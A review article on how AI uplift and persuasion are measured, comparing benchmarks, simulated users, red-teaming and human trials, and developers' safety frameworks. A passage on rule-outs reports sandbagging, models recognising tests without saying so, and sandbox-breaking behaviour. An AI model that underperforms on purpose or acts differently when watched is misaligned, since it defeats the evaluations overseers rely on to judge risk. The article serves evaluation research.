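# Surrogate Tests and Human Trials of AI Uplift and Persuasion, and the Order in Which to Run Them

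## What uplift and persuasion tests measure, and what can stand in for a human trial

Tests of AI uplift measure how much an AI system changes what people can achieve, compared with having only the usual tools, such as web search. Tests of AI persuasion measure how far a system changes what people believe or do. Developers and governments use both to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The most direct method is a human trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions, such as with and without AI, and compare their results. Human trials are slow, so researchers often use cheaper or safer measurements, known as surrogates, instead, most commonly benchmarks, simulated users and expert red-teaming. Researchers disagree about whether surrogates or human trials should come first, partly because "uplift" has several meanings and "first" has two.

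### Capability, uplift and persuasion

A capability is something a model can do by itself, such as answering virology questions or writing working code. Uplift is the change in people's results when they have the model. Organizations use the term quite differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks, while OpenAI has used it for gains from one model version to the next, measured without human users. The same paper prefers "treatment effect", because "uplift" presupposes an improvement that may not occur. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials, calls the term a misnomer for the same reason. "Uplift" is still the usual term, and is best read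 as including zero and negative changes.

What counts as uplift also depends on who the user is and what they lack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift poorly defined for this reason, and recommends measuring success at several points along a task rather than only at the end.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. They also separate propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is whether people's beliefs or behaviour change. Researchers can measure propensity by counting cues in the model's text, but measuring efficacy requires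 someone to converse with the model.

A model can be highly capable and still give no clear uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose language models that did well on biology benchmarks, at a time when leading models were outscoring experts on such tests. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, half with the models and half with only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the data are consistent with anything from a large loss to a more than twofold gain, so the result does not rule out uplift. The chat records suggest two reasons why the models did not help more. Participants had trouble getting accurate, task-specific answers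 from them, and on one task the models often supplied incorrect details.

### Putting a number on the change

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an uplift ratio, U:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If U is 1, AI makes no difference to the success rate. Uplift can also be measured by D, the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and 15% succeed with it. Then U = 15 ÷ 5 = 3, and D = 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. Of 1,000 people who try the task with AI, 150 succeed instead of 50.

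| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | D (percentage points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 10% | no finite value | 10 | no finite value |

Neither U, the ratio of the two success rates, nor the difference between them is enough alone. U is 3 for both a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 5% to 15%, but the second rise adds fifty times as many successes. A rise from 50% to 60% adds as many successes as one from 5% to 15%, but its U is only 1.2.

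When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio U requires dividing by zero, so it has no finite value whether AI lifts success to 1% or to 90%. D still differs between the two cases. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that people who could not do the task at all now can. In a small trial, chance can trigger this flag. If the true success rate without AI is 5%, a comparison group of 20 people will contain no successes about 36% of the time (0.95^20), and U will look infinite even if its true value is 3. Raw counts are the best protection against this misreading.

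The odds ratio in the table's last column compares successes per failure, while U compares successes per attempt, and readers easily confuse the two. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and a little over 17% with language models, so U is about 3.4 and D is about 12 points.

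Persuasion trials usually report the effect as a difference between groups. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them chat with an AI or a human persuader, and asked again. The effect is the difference in final agreement, in percentage points, between these people and a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A ratio would be of little use here, since a neutral chat should hardly change anyone's views.

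The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did, or about 13 points further than the neutral chat. Akbulut and colleagues use a different baseline, information cards that already favour one side, so their trials measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading material.

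### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Two groups are enough to calculate U, but they don't show what the human contributed. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing people with and without AI gives the uplift. Comparing the human-AI pair with the model alone shows whether the person added anything or merely passed on the model's answer. To measure this, they define a synergy ratio, S, as the pair's performance divided by that of the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher.

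Zhang and colleagues' results show why the AI-alone condition is useful, because people using AI can score either lower or higher than a model working alone. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 0.051 with the internet and 0.277 with AI, a U of about 5.4. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253 while a model alone scored 0.492, an S of about 0.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard short-answer questions, novices with AI scored 0.278, higher than the best model alone, which scored 0.211.

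In research on human-AI teamwork, complementarity means that a human-AI pair does better than either the human or the AI alone. Uplift requires only that the pair do better than the human alone. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) adds the requirement that every user benefit. Trials normally report averages, which can rise even when some participants do worse.

Persuasion has no real AI-alone condition, because testing it requires a person whose mind might change. The nearest equivalent is to count the manipulative cues in a model's output, but Akbulut and colleagues found that this count did not consistently predict whether people changed.

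### The instruments

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or computer-based tasks that a model does without human participants, scored the same way each time. The score is often the share of tasks the model got right. In several of the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, for example, the model had to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, treats such scores as estimates of an underlying capability, and typically as low estimates, because better prompts, tools or extra training can draw more out of the same model. Trying to do this is called elicitation. A score can also be too high if the answers have leaked into the model's training data.

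A simulated user is a language model told to act as a person. The tester writes a description of that person, such as a voter with certain views or a beginner with a certain goal, and has the model talk to the system under test. This yields a transcript and whatever the simulated person reports or produces at the end, such as a belief on a 0–100 scale. The method captures some of the back-and-forth that a fixed question set leaves out. But any "change of mind" is a change in generated text, and Akbulut and colleagues think the realism of the simulation limits what such tests can show.

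In expert red-teaming, specialists use their own prompts, knowledge and persistence to probe a model for harmful abilities. This produces transcripts and a judgement of how dangerous the model's answers are. The judgement is about the model, although a more skilled expert may extract more from it. There is usually no comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues object that red-teaming tends to stop once harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could act on it or could have found the same help through a web search. Red-teaming also searches for the worst case, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* stresses, so it does not describe what a typical user would get.

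Only a human trial measures people's performance, by comparing the results of a group with AI access to those of a group without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in results can be attributed to AI access rather than to talent or motivation. Keeping the comparison group from using AI now takes some effort. Hong and colleagues blocked language models both on participants' laptops and on the network. Their assessors judged each result without knowing which group it came from.

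### What a surrogate replaces

A surrogate may replace the person, the task, the outcome or the judge, and many tests replace more than one of them.

Benchmarks involve no human participants, and tests with simulated users replace them with imitations. Human trials make a milder substitution. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, whereas the real concern is attackers. Trials also change the task, because researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to prepare an attack and instead choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that results on this stand-in task predict results on closely related tasks before anyone extends them to the harmful one.

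Researchers can replace the outcome that matters with one that comes earlier or is easier to measure, such as a correct written answer instead of a finished laboratory procedure, or a stated opinion instead of a vote. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues went beyond stated opinions by counting real-money donations to a charity. Researchers can also replace the judge, by having an expert grade a plan instead of finding out whether it works, or having a language model grade it instead of the expert.

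A human trial may itself use surrogates. In several of the trials that Vaccaro and colleagues review, participants drafted plans for acquiring or using a biological weapon, and the researchers scored the plans with a grading scheme. In one such trial, Anthropic measured a U of 2.5 for its model Claude Opus 4. Plans written with the model scored 2.5 times as high as plans written without it, which does not mean that 2.5 times as many people would have succeeded.

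A ratio of grades also depends on where the scale begins. If plans score 20 with AI and 10 without, U is 2. Adding ten points to every plan for neat presentation lowers U to 1.5, even though the gap between the plans is still ten points. Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units and so allows comparison across tasks, but this works only if zero on each scale means no ability at all.

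Tests called "human trials" therefore differ widely in how close they come to the harm. Zhang and colleagues used real novices but took their tasks and scoring from benchmarks, while Hong and colleagues required physical work and checked the physical results.

### Two meanings of "first"

In one sense, "first" means earlier in the testing of a single model. A developer with a new model might run benchmarks this week, bring in red-teamers next week and start a trial after that. The early tests can then serve as gates, meaning that the developer uses their results to decide whether to run the next, more expensive test. If the model scores poorly enough on a benchmark, the developer may treat the score as a rule-out, a result taken to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and stop testing.

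The other sense concerns evidence across many models: which kind must exist before another kind deserves trust. A score of 40% on a biology benchmark implies nothing definite about uplift until somebody has compared such scores with human results. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to do this with a regression of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

where each B is a model's score on one benchmark and each β is the change in predicted uplift for a one-point rise in that score. Researchers can estimate the βs only from models that have been through both benchmarks and human trials. After that, a new model needs only the benchmarks, plus a trial as an occasional spot check or when predicted uplift passes a set threshold. This is a form of calibration, the use of a sample of human results to correct the estimates a surrogate gives. Under such a scheme the human trials come first as evidence, and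 the benchmarks still come first on the calendar for each new model.

There are three positions on these questions. The first is that developers should run cheap surrogate tests on every model and move to human trials only when those tests cannot rule out a danger. The second is that developers should trust surrogates only where human trials have calibrated them. For this reason, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes a separate pipeline of in-depth trials in addition to the tests done at each release. The third rejects a fixed order and holds that the choice of test should depend on the decision it has to inform. Paskov and colleagues similarly ask for evaluation practice to match the decisions that rest on it. These positions overlap. SecureBio, for example, defends using benchmarks to rule out dangers, and also hopes that a small number of good trials will anchor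 a much larger and cheaper programme of benchmark testing.

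## The case for running surrogate tests first

Supporters of running surrogate tests first argue that a model that fails an easier test will not help people with a harder task. They add that surrogate tests fit into the short gap between training and release, that testers can repeat them in the same form on each new model, and that the tests spare human participants.

### The rule-out argument

The first reason carries the most weight, because it allows a developer to stop testing. The argument runs as follows:

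1. To help a person with a harmful task, a model needs a certain ability, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed.
2. A model with that ability will do well on a test of it, provided the testers elicit everything the model can do.
3. The testers did so, and the model did badly.
4. The model therefore lacks the ability and cannot help people with the harmful task.

A surrogate test only has to be easier than the harmful task and require an ability that the task also requires. It does not have to resemble the harm closely. For example, a model that cannot answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to guide a beginner through laboratory work on them.

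The inference works only for low scores. The high-scoring models in Hong and colleagues' trial gave no clear uplift, but this doesn't weaken the rule-out argument, because a high score leads only to more testing. A counterexample would be a model that scored badly and still gave people substantial help.

Such a case is possible because the first step can fail. A person may need help with something other than what the test measures. People can also do better with a model than the model does alone, as Zhang and colleagues' novices did on Humanity's Last Exam, so a model's own score is not a strict ceiling on what its users can do. SecureBio defends rule-outs but concedes that researchers do not yet understand well how test scores relate to potential for harm. It claims only that a poor result from a properly elicited model increases confidence that the corresponding risk is absent. It also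 warns that missing a real danger is far worse than raising a false alarm, which is a reason to rely on clear failures rather than narrow ones.

### Speed and repetition

Human trials are slow compared with product releases. METR estimates that companies have days or a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues required more than a year of dedicated work from a team of four, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The gap may widen. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the company's growing use of automated tests by saying that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

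Benchmarks also make models easy to compare, because testers can give this month's model the same questions they gave last year's. A second human trial never repeats the first as exactly, because it has new participants, who may have had more practice with AI. When a benchmark becomes too easy, testers can run both it and its replacement on some of the same models to keep a continuous record.

### SecureBio's hierarchy of evidence

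SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, which draw on past weapons attempts, interviews with experts and forecasting exercises. These arguments persuaded funders to pay for the first research, but they rarely convince a sceptic. The second tier is "evals", SecureBio's word for any test of a model's abilities done on a computer, from multiple-choice exams to long questioning by experts. The third is uplift studies in which people do real laboratory work, and the highest is actual incidents and near-misses.

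Evidence from the top tier arrives too late to prevent the first harm, and it may not show how much AI contributed. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could support weapons development. Such a report does not establish what those scientists could have done without AI. SecureBio expects the same difficulty after a real attack, because it thinks the first attackers will probably be people who were already almost capable of one.

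SecureBio compares evals to in vitro studies in drug discovery, which test a compound on cells or molecules outside a living body. Both provide better evidence than reasoning from theory and weaker evidence than a trial with people, and both exist because trials cost so much. The comparison supports running surrogates before trials, but gives less support to running them instead of trials. A drug that does well in vitro must still go through trials before anyone may sell it, whereas developers often release a model based on evals.

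SecureBio also does not want trials to be rushed. It considers small trials, such as one with ten friends in a laboratory rented for a weekend, hardly better than anecdote, and it counts only Hong and colleagues' trial as large enough so far. A trial with too few participants or too hard a task may be unable to detect an effect, and readers may take the null result to mean that there is no risk. If researchers wait until surrogate tests have shown where a danger might lie, they have a better chance of choosing the right task and participants.

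### The dispute about cost

SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that a good uplift study costs millions. METR's figures show a smaller gap. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, while two leading biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively.

These are the costs of building a test, and a benchmark's advantage is that testers can reuse it. If they screened ten models with LAB-Bench before it became too easy, its development would cost $290,000 per model. If they screened only two, it would cost $1.45 million per model, not far below the price of the trial. METR points out that models now beat most biology benchmarks within months, after which the tests lose much of their value for ruling out danger.

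Researchers can also save money on trials by testing more than one model in each. METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, and that adding a second model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. But to get a separate result for each model, researchers must either recruit more participants or divide the existing ones among the models, which leaves fewer people in each comparison. Benchmarks are not always much cheaper to create than trials, but running an existing benchmark on one more model is still far cheaper than running a new trial. METR thinks that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well.

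### How developers put the view into practice

The simplest staged scheme is METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models lag behind the leaders'. It starts with low-cost evaluations and general capability thresholds, and moves to tests for particular hazards only later. The leading developers' schemes are looser. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), none of which makes a human trial a fixed step.

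| Developer | Routine testing | What triggers closer study | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated "scalable evaluations" | An internal safety group wants more evidence | A "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or an outside laboratory study |
| Google DeepMind | "Early warning evaluations" | A model reaches an "alert threshold" | Analysis of how close the model is to a critical level, with outside experts as needed |
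| Anthropic | Evaluations that the policy does not fix in advance | The company judges a model "significantly more capable" than those it has analysed | A published analysis of the model's risks |

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test in advance. If a model stays below these thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, may rule out the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. If the model scores higher, the group may ask for a deep dive, or it may accept that the model has the capability and turn to safeguards without a human trial. OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2026 about Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities.

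OpenAI defines its "High" biological threshold by uplift, meaning whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The automated tests measure only proxies for that help, so the committee has to judge from them whether a model has reached the threshold, unless it orders a study with people.

Google DeepMind leaves a safety margin by setting its alert thresholds so that a model should trigger an alert in one round of testing before it could reach a critical level by the next. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, the company aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and after every three months of further training. Under the current version, updates to a released model get lighter checks. The company looks first at general benchmarks,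 may then run short versions of the early warning tests, and repeats the full assessment only if the gain in ability could undermine its earlier case for safety. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company still finds it far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* approves of much in the latest version but objects that it relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

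Anthropic's policy sets no such thresholds for scores. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model is dangerous. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already covered. Its practice has varied by model. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists only automated evaluations of biological risk, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, also includes human-run evaluations.

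Anthropic also uses already tested models as reference points. It distinguishes CB-1, the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, from CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in that model's *System Card* (2026), partly because its results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1. This comparison saves work, but any mistake about the first model carries over to the second.

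Anthropic's exercises with human participants are not always controlled trials. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's account of an exercise with a later model, Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. These are participants' own judgments, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide. No report from the exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic does not say what score would have changed its mind, and without such a score outsiders cannot check whether a test works as a gate.

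Human trials have been rare at any stage. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one. That trial had groups of 8 to 10 people and lasted up to two days. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 combined such trials with benchmarks and red-teaming. The company could not rule out a dangerous degree of uplift and released the model under stricter safeguards.

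Persuasion fits into these schemes less well. OpenAI leaves it out of the *Preparedness Framework* because it judges that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and handles it through other policies. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory.

### When a low score does not rule out danger

How confidently a low score can rule out a capability depends on how well the test elicits what the model can do. OpenAI tries to guard against weak elicitation by testing at the highest settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it may also train the model further for the test, as an attacker could. Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may find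 better methods after release. A low score from this kind of testing is good evidence of what the model can't do now, but that evidence weakens over time.

Some models may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's remedy is to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do. The second option gives up the simple rule-out argument, because the developer no longer treats the low score as an accurate measure of the model's ability. Developers also have a motive to make their models score low. SecureBio notes that a company could suppress a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities while those abilities continued to grow.

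Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. Models do seem to be getting better at recognising tests, which is necessary for sandbagging but not the same thing. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the two newest Claude models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Counting such remarks may understate the problem, because the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, states that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it.

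Saturation is the most common difficulty. The rule-out argument works only for models that fail the test, so a test that every new model passes cannot clear any of them. METR says that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Before then, companies could point to benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. METR concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

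Developers can respond with harder tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help beginners with known weapons, so its assessments now concentrate on whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers. Its newest automated test on that question dates from May 2026. In other areas, harder tests have not kept up. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and measured influence on simulated people.

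A developer can also become able to rule out a risk again by changing the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. It also reports that the company accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but finds that they fall short of the new threshold. Readers can therefore learn little from a statement that a model "has not reached the threshold" unless they know where the threshold lies.

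Despite these problems, the rule-out argument is still sound for models that clearly lack an ability even after thorough elicitation. This includes many smaller or older models but fewer and fewer of the leading ones, at least for helping beginners in biology.

### The argument from research ethics

Medical ethics has long required researchers to gather other evidence before they experiment on people. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors, says researchers should base an experiment on animal results and knowledge of the disease, so that the expected results justify it. The 2024 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki says they should build on the scientific literature and adequate laboratory work, with animal experiments where appropriate. Such evidence protects participants from avoidable injury and keeps researchers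 from using people in a study that was unlikely to teach anything.

The second purpose carries over easily to AI. A trial of a model that fails every relevant benchmark would use up months of volunteers' time to confirm what the developer already had good reason to believe.

The first purpose applies only partly to uplift trials. Participants doing harmless stand-in tasks face ordinary laboratory hazards and any bad advice from a model, though testers can check its safety advice beforehand. The greater danger is to third parties, whom someone might later attack with a model's help. A trial can add to that danger by giving outsiders a model without safeguards, as Anthropic's early trial did with a version of Claude. Surrogate tests reduce this danger but don't remove it, because a benchmark that closely matches a real threat itself contains dangerous information. SecureBio accepts that developers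 may have to keep such benchmarks private, even though this reduces outside scrutiny.

Third parties are exposed to a model mostly after its release. Patients outside a drug's trials generally do not receive it until the trials end, but a new AI model may be in public use for months before anyone has tested its effect on users. METR thinks this can be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards after bad trial results. It does not extend this view to irreversible releases, such as published weights. The ethical case for screening a model before a trial therefore does not justify releasing it after screening alone.

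Persuasion trials are closer to the situation the two codes were written for, because the person at risk is the participant. Someone who comes to believe a false claim about medicine or money may act on it. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking the messages a system sends to simulated users and removing false claims before any volunteer sees them. This check cannot show how strongly volunteers will react, since cue counts did not consistently predict reactions in Akbulut and colleagues' trials. A cautious researcher would therefore begin with a small group and a low-stakes topic, and tell participants afterwards what the system was trying to do.

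## The case for anchoring surrogates in human trials

Screening models with surrogate tests works only if testers know what the scores imply about people. Supporters of anchoring argue that nobody can know this until researchers have tested some models both ways, so at least a few human trials must come first. For example, Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biological tests, found that the published benchmarks in the developers' latest reports had all saturated rapidly. Such benchmarks leave out many complications of real laboratory work, so it is hard to tell what the high scores mean for actual risk.

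Human trials can also settle disagreements that benchmarks leave open. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, experts disagreed about how often novices could complete the laboratory tasks without AI. The trial measured this in its comparison group, which METR expects will make later trials easier to interpret. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of forecasters' estimates of biological risk narrowed notably once they knew the trial's results. By then they had also seen one another's forecasts, which may explain part of the agreement, and they could agree and still be wrong. They predicted that a finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would be associated with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

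### METR's twice-yearly trials

METR accepts that developers cannot run a trial for every release. Its proposal separates the trials from the release schedule:

1. About every six months, and more often later, researchers run an in-depth trial, preferably with several models.
2. Forecasters record their predictions beforehand, and developers consider which results would require stronger safeguards.
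3. Researchers use the trial's results to check what the benchmarks imply.
4. Until the next trial, developers run the benchmarks on each new model and read the scores in the light of the last one.
5. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, developers tighten the safeguards on models already in use.

Suppose a trial ends in January and finds little uplift from a model that scores 60% on a benchmark. A model released in March that scores 62% is probably not a great concern. If a model released in May scores 85%, the January trial offers little guidance, and the developer should be cautious until the next trial's results arrive in July. METR thinks recent filters for biological and chemical content probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so developers also need to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

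Each trial anchors the benchmarks for only some dangers. Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do laboratory work, which does not directly show whether AI helps teams of experts design something new. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials of expert uplift now, but expects them to be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

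An anchor can also be too low. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, though this might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. If a trial understates what people will eventually achieve with a model, so will every benchmark score that researchers interpret through that trial. METR therefore regards trials as the "first among equals" and wants policymakers to keep considering other evidence.

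### Correlates of uplift

METR leaves open how researchers should use a trial to check a benchmark. SecureBio suggests looking for "correlates of uplift", a name it adapts from vaccine research. Correlates of protection are easily measured features of the immune response, such as antibody levels, that researchers use to estimate how well a vaccine will work in patients. For AI, the method would run as follows:

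1. Researchers keep detailed records of how participants used the models during a trial.
2. They work out where each participant failed or succeeded, and what part the model's advice played.
3. They find benchmark questions that test a model on the same points, or write new ones.
4. They check whether models that differ on these questions also differ in how much they help people.
5. If so, developers can run the questions on every new model, including before its release.

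In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues began with the records of the 153-person trial. One task required participants to choose a suitable method and select materials from a supplied set before starting laboratory work. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 people completed the task, which seemed to show that a lack of hands-on skill had stopped most of the others.

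The notebooks showed, however, that many participants had requested wrong items along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 participants used the right materials in their final attempts, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate in the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) that the original count implied. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

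Based on these records, a benchmark could usefully test whether a model helps a novice make these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also did much worse on badly written prompts, so a good benchmark would need to include the kinds of questions novices really ask.

Better answers are still a surrogate result. A participant may ignore good advice, or follow it and fail at the next step. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future trials could find more uplift. Step 4 requires results from human trials of models that differ in ability. Until researchers have those results, the correlates are well-informed guesses about what to measure.

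### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose using their regression of U on benchmark scores mainly for minor new versions of a model. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the regression predicts a high U. They expect each kind of danger to need its own benchmarks, so biology and cyber would have separate equations.

With three benchmarks, the equation is:

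U ≈ β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + β₃B₃

Each B is a benchmark score, and β₁, β₂ and β₃ are the slopes that link the scores to U. The intercept, β₀, is missing from Vaccaro and colleagues' formula, but the equation needs one because a useless model should leave U close to 1. Taken literally, their version predicts a U of 0 for a model that scores zero on every benchmark, which would mean that people using it achieve nothing.

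Suppose four models have been through both the benchmarks and comparable human trials, with these invented results:

| Model | B₁ (%) | B₂ (%) | B₃ (%) | U in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 30 | 10 | 1.0 |
| X | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.5 |
| Y | 50 | 60 | 40 | 1.9 |
| Z | 70 | 70 | 60 | 2.9 |

The best-fitting equation is U = 1.3 + 0.02B₁ − 0.04B₂ + 0.05B₃. For model Y it gives 1.3 + 1.0 − 2.4 + 2.0 = 1.9, which is exactly the trial result, and it also matches the results for the other three models exactly.

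The perfect fit is not evidence that the equation works. The equation has four unknowns, an intercept and three slopes, and was fitted to only four trials. With these scores, it can fit any four trial results exactly, and no trial is left over to measure how large its errors are.

A small change in the data can reverse a benchmark's effect on predicted uplift. If U had been 2.2 instead of 1.9 in model Y's trial, the best-fitting equation would be U = 0.3 + 0.01B₁ + 0.01B₂ + 0.02B₃. This equation would also fit perfectly, but a higher score on the second benchmark would raise predicted uplift instead of lowering it.

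Suppose a new model scores 80, 90 and 60. It does at least as well as model Z on every benchmark, yet the original equation predicts a U of 2.3 for it, below Z's 2.9. The revised equation predicts 3.2. If the developer runs a human trial whenever predicted U exceeds 3, chance variation in one old trial would determine whether the new model gets a trial.

Using fewer predictors helps. If the researchers average the three benchmarks into one score, they have only an intercept and one slope to estimate. The line now misses the trial results by up to 0.2, which gives some idea of its error, and its prediction for the new model only moves from 3.2 to 3.3 when Y's result changes. But with the original data, a standard 95% prediction interval for the new model's U still runs from about 2.0 to 4.3, so the researchers cannot tell which side of the threshold the model falls on. Averaging also hides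 whether one benchmark predicts uplift much better than the others.

### How many trials the regression needs

The usual guidance comes from medicine, where researchers use the same kind of regression to explain why trials differ. The mailing-list thread *rule of thumb miminum number of studies per factor level meta-regression* quotes the *Cochrane Handbook*, a guide to combining medical studies, which reports the typical advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in the equation. Three benchmarks would therefore need about 30 comparable trial results, and a single combined score about ten. The convention has no clear origin, and the handbook warns that even ten studies can be too few when the characteristic is unevenly spread across them.

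At METR's rate of two trials a year, 30 results would take 15 years if each trial tested one model, or five years if each tested three. For a single combined score, four trials with three models each would supply 12 results in two years. But results from the same trial provide less information than results from separate trials, because they share a task and usually a comparison group. An unusually weak comparison group would inflate U for all three models.

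There are not yet enough comparable trials. Vaccaro and colleagues' review, from January 2026, lists nine published evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, and four of them report no usable figure for U. The other five cover tasks ranging from answering research questions to planning an attack. Only two entries, both from Anthropic, list the same task. Together they give four values of U, the same number as in the invented data.

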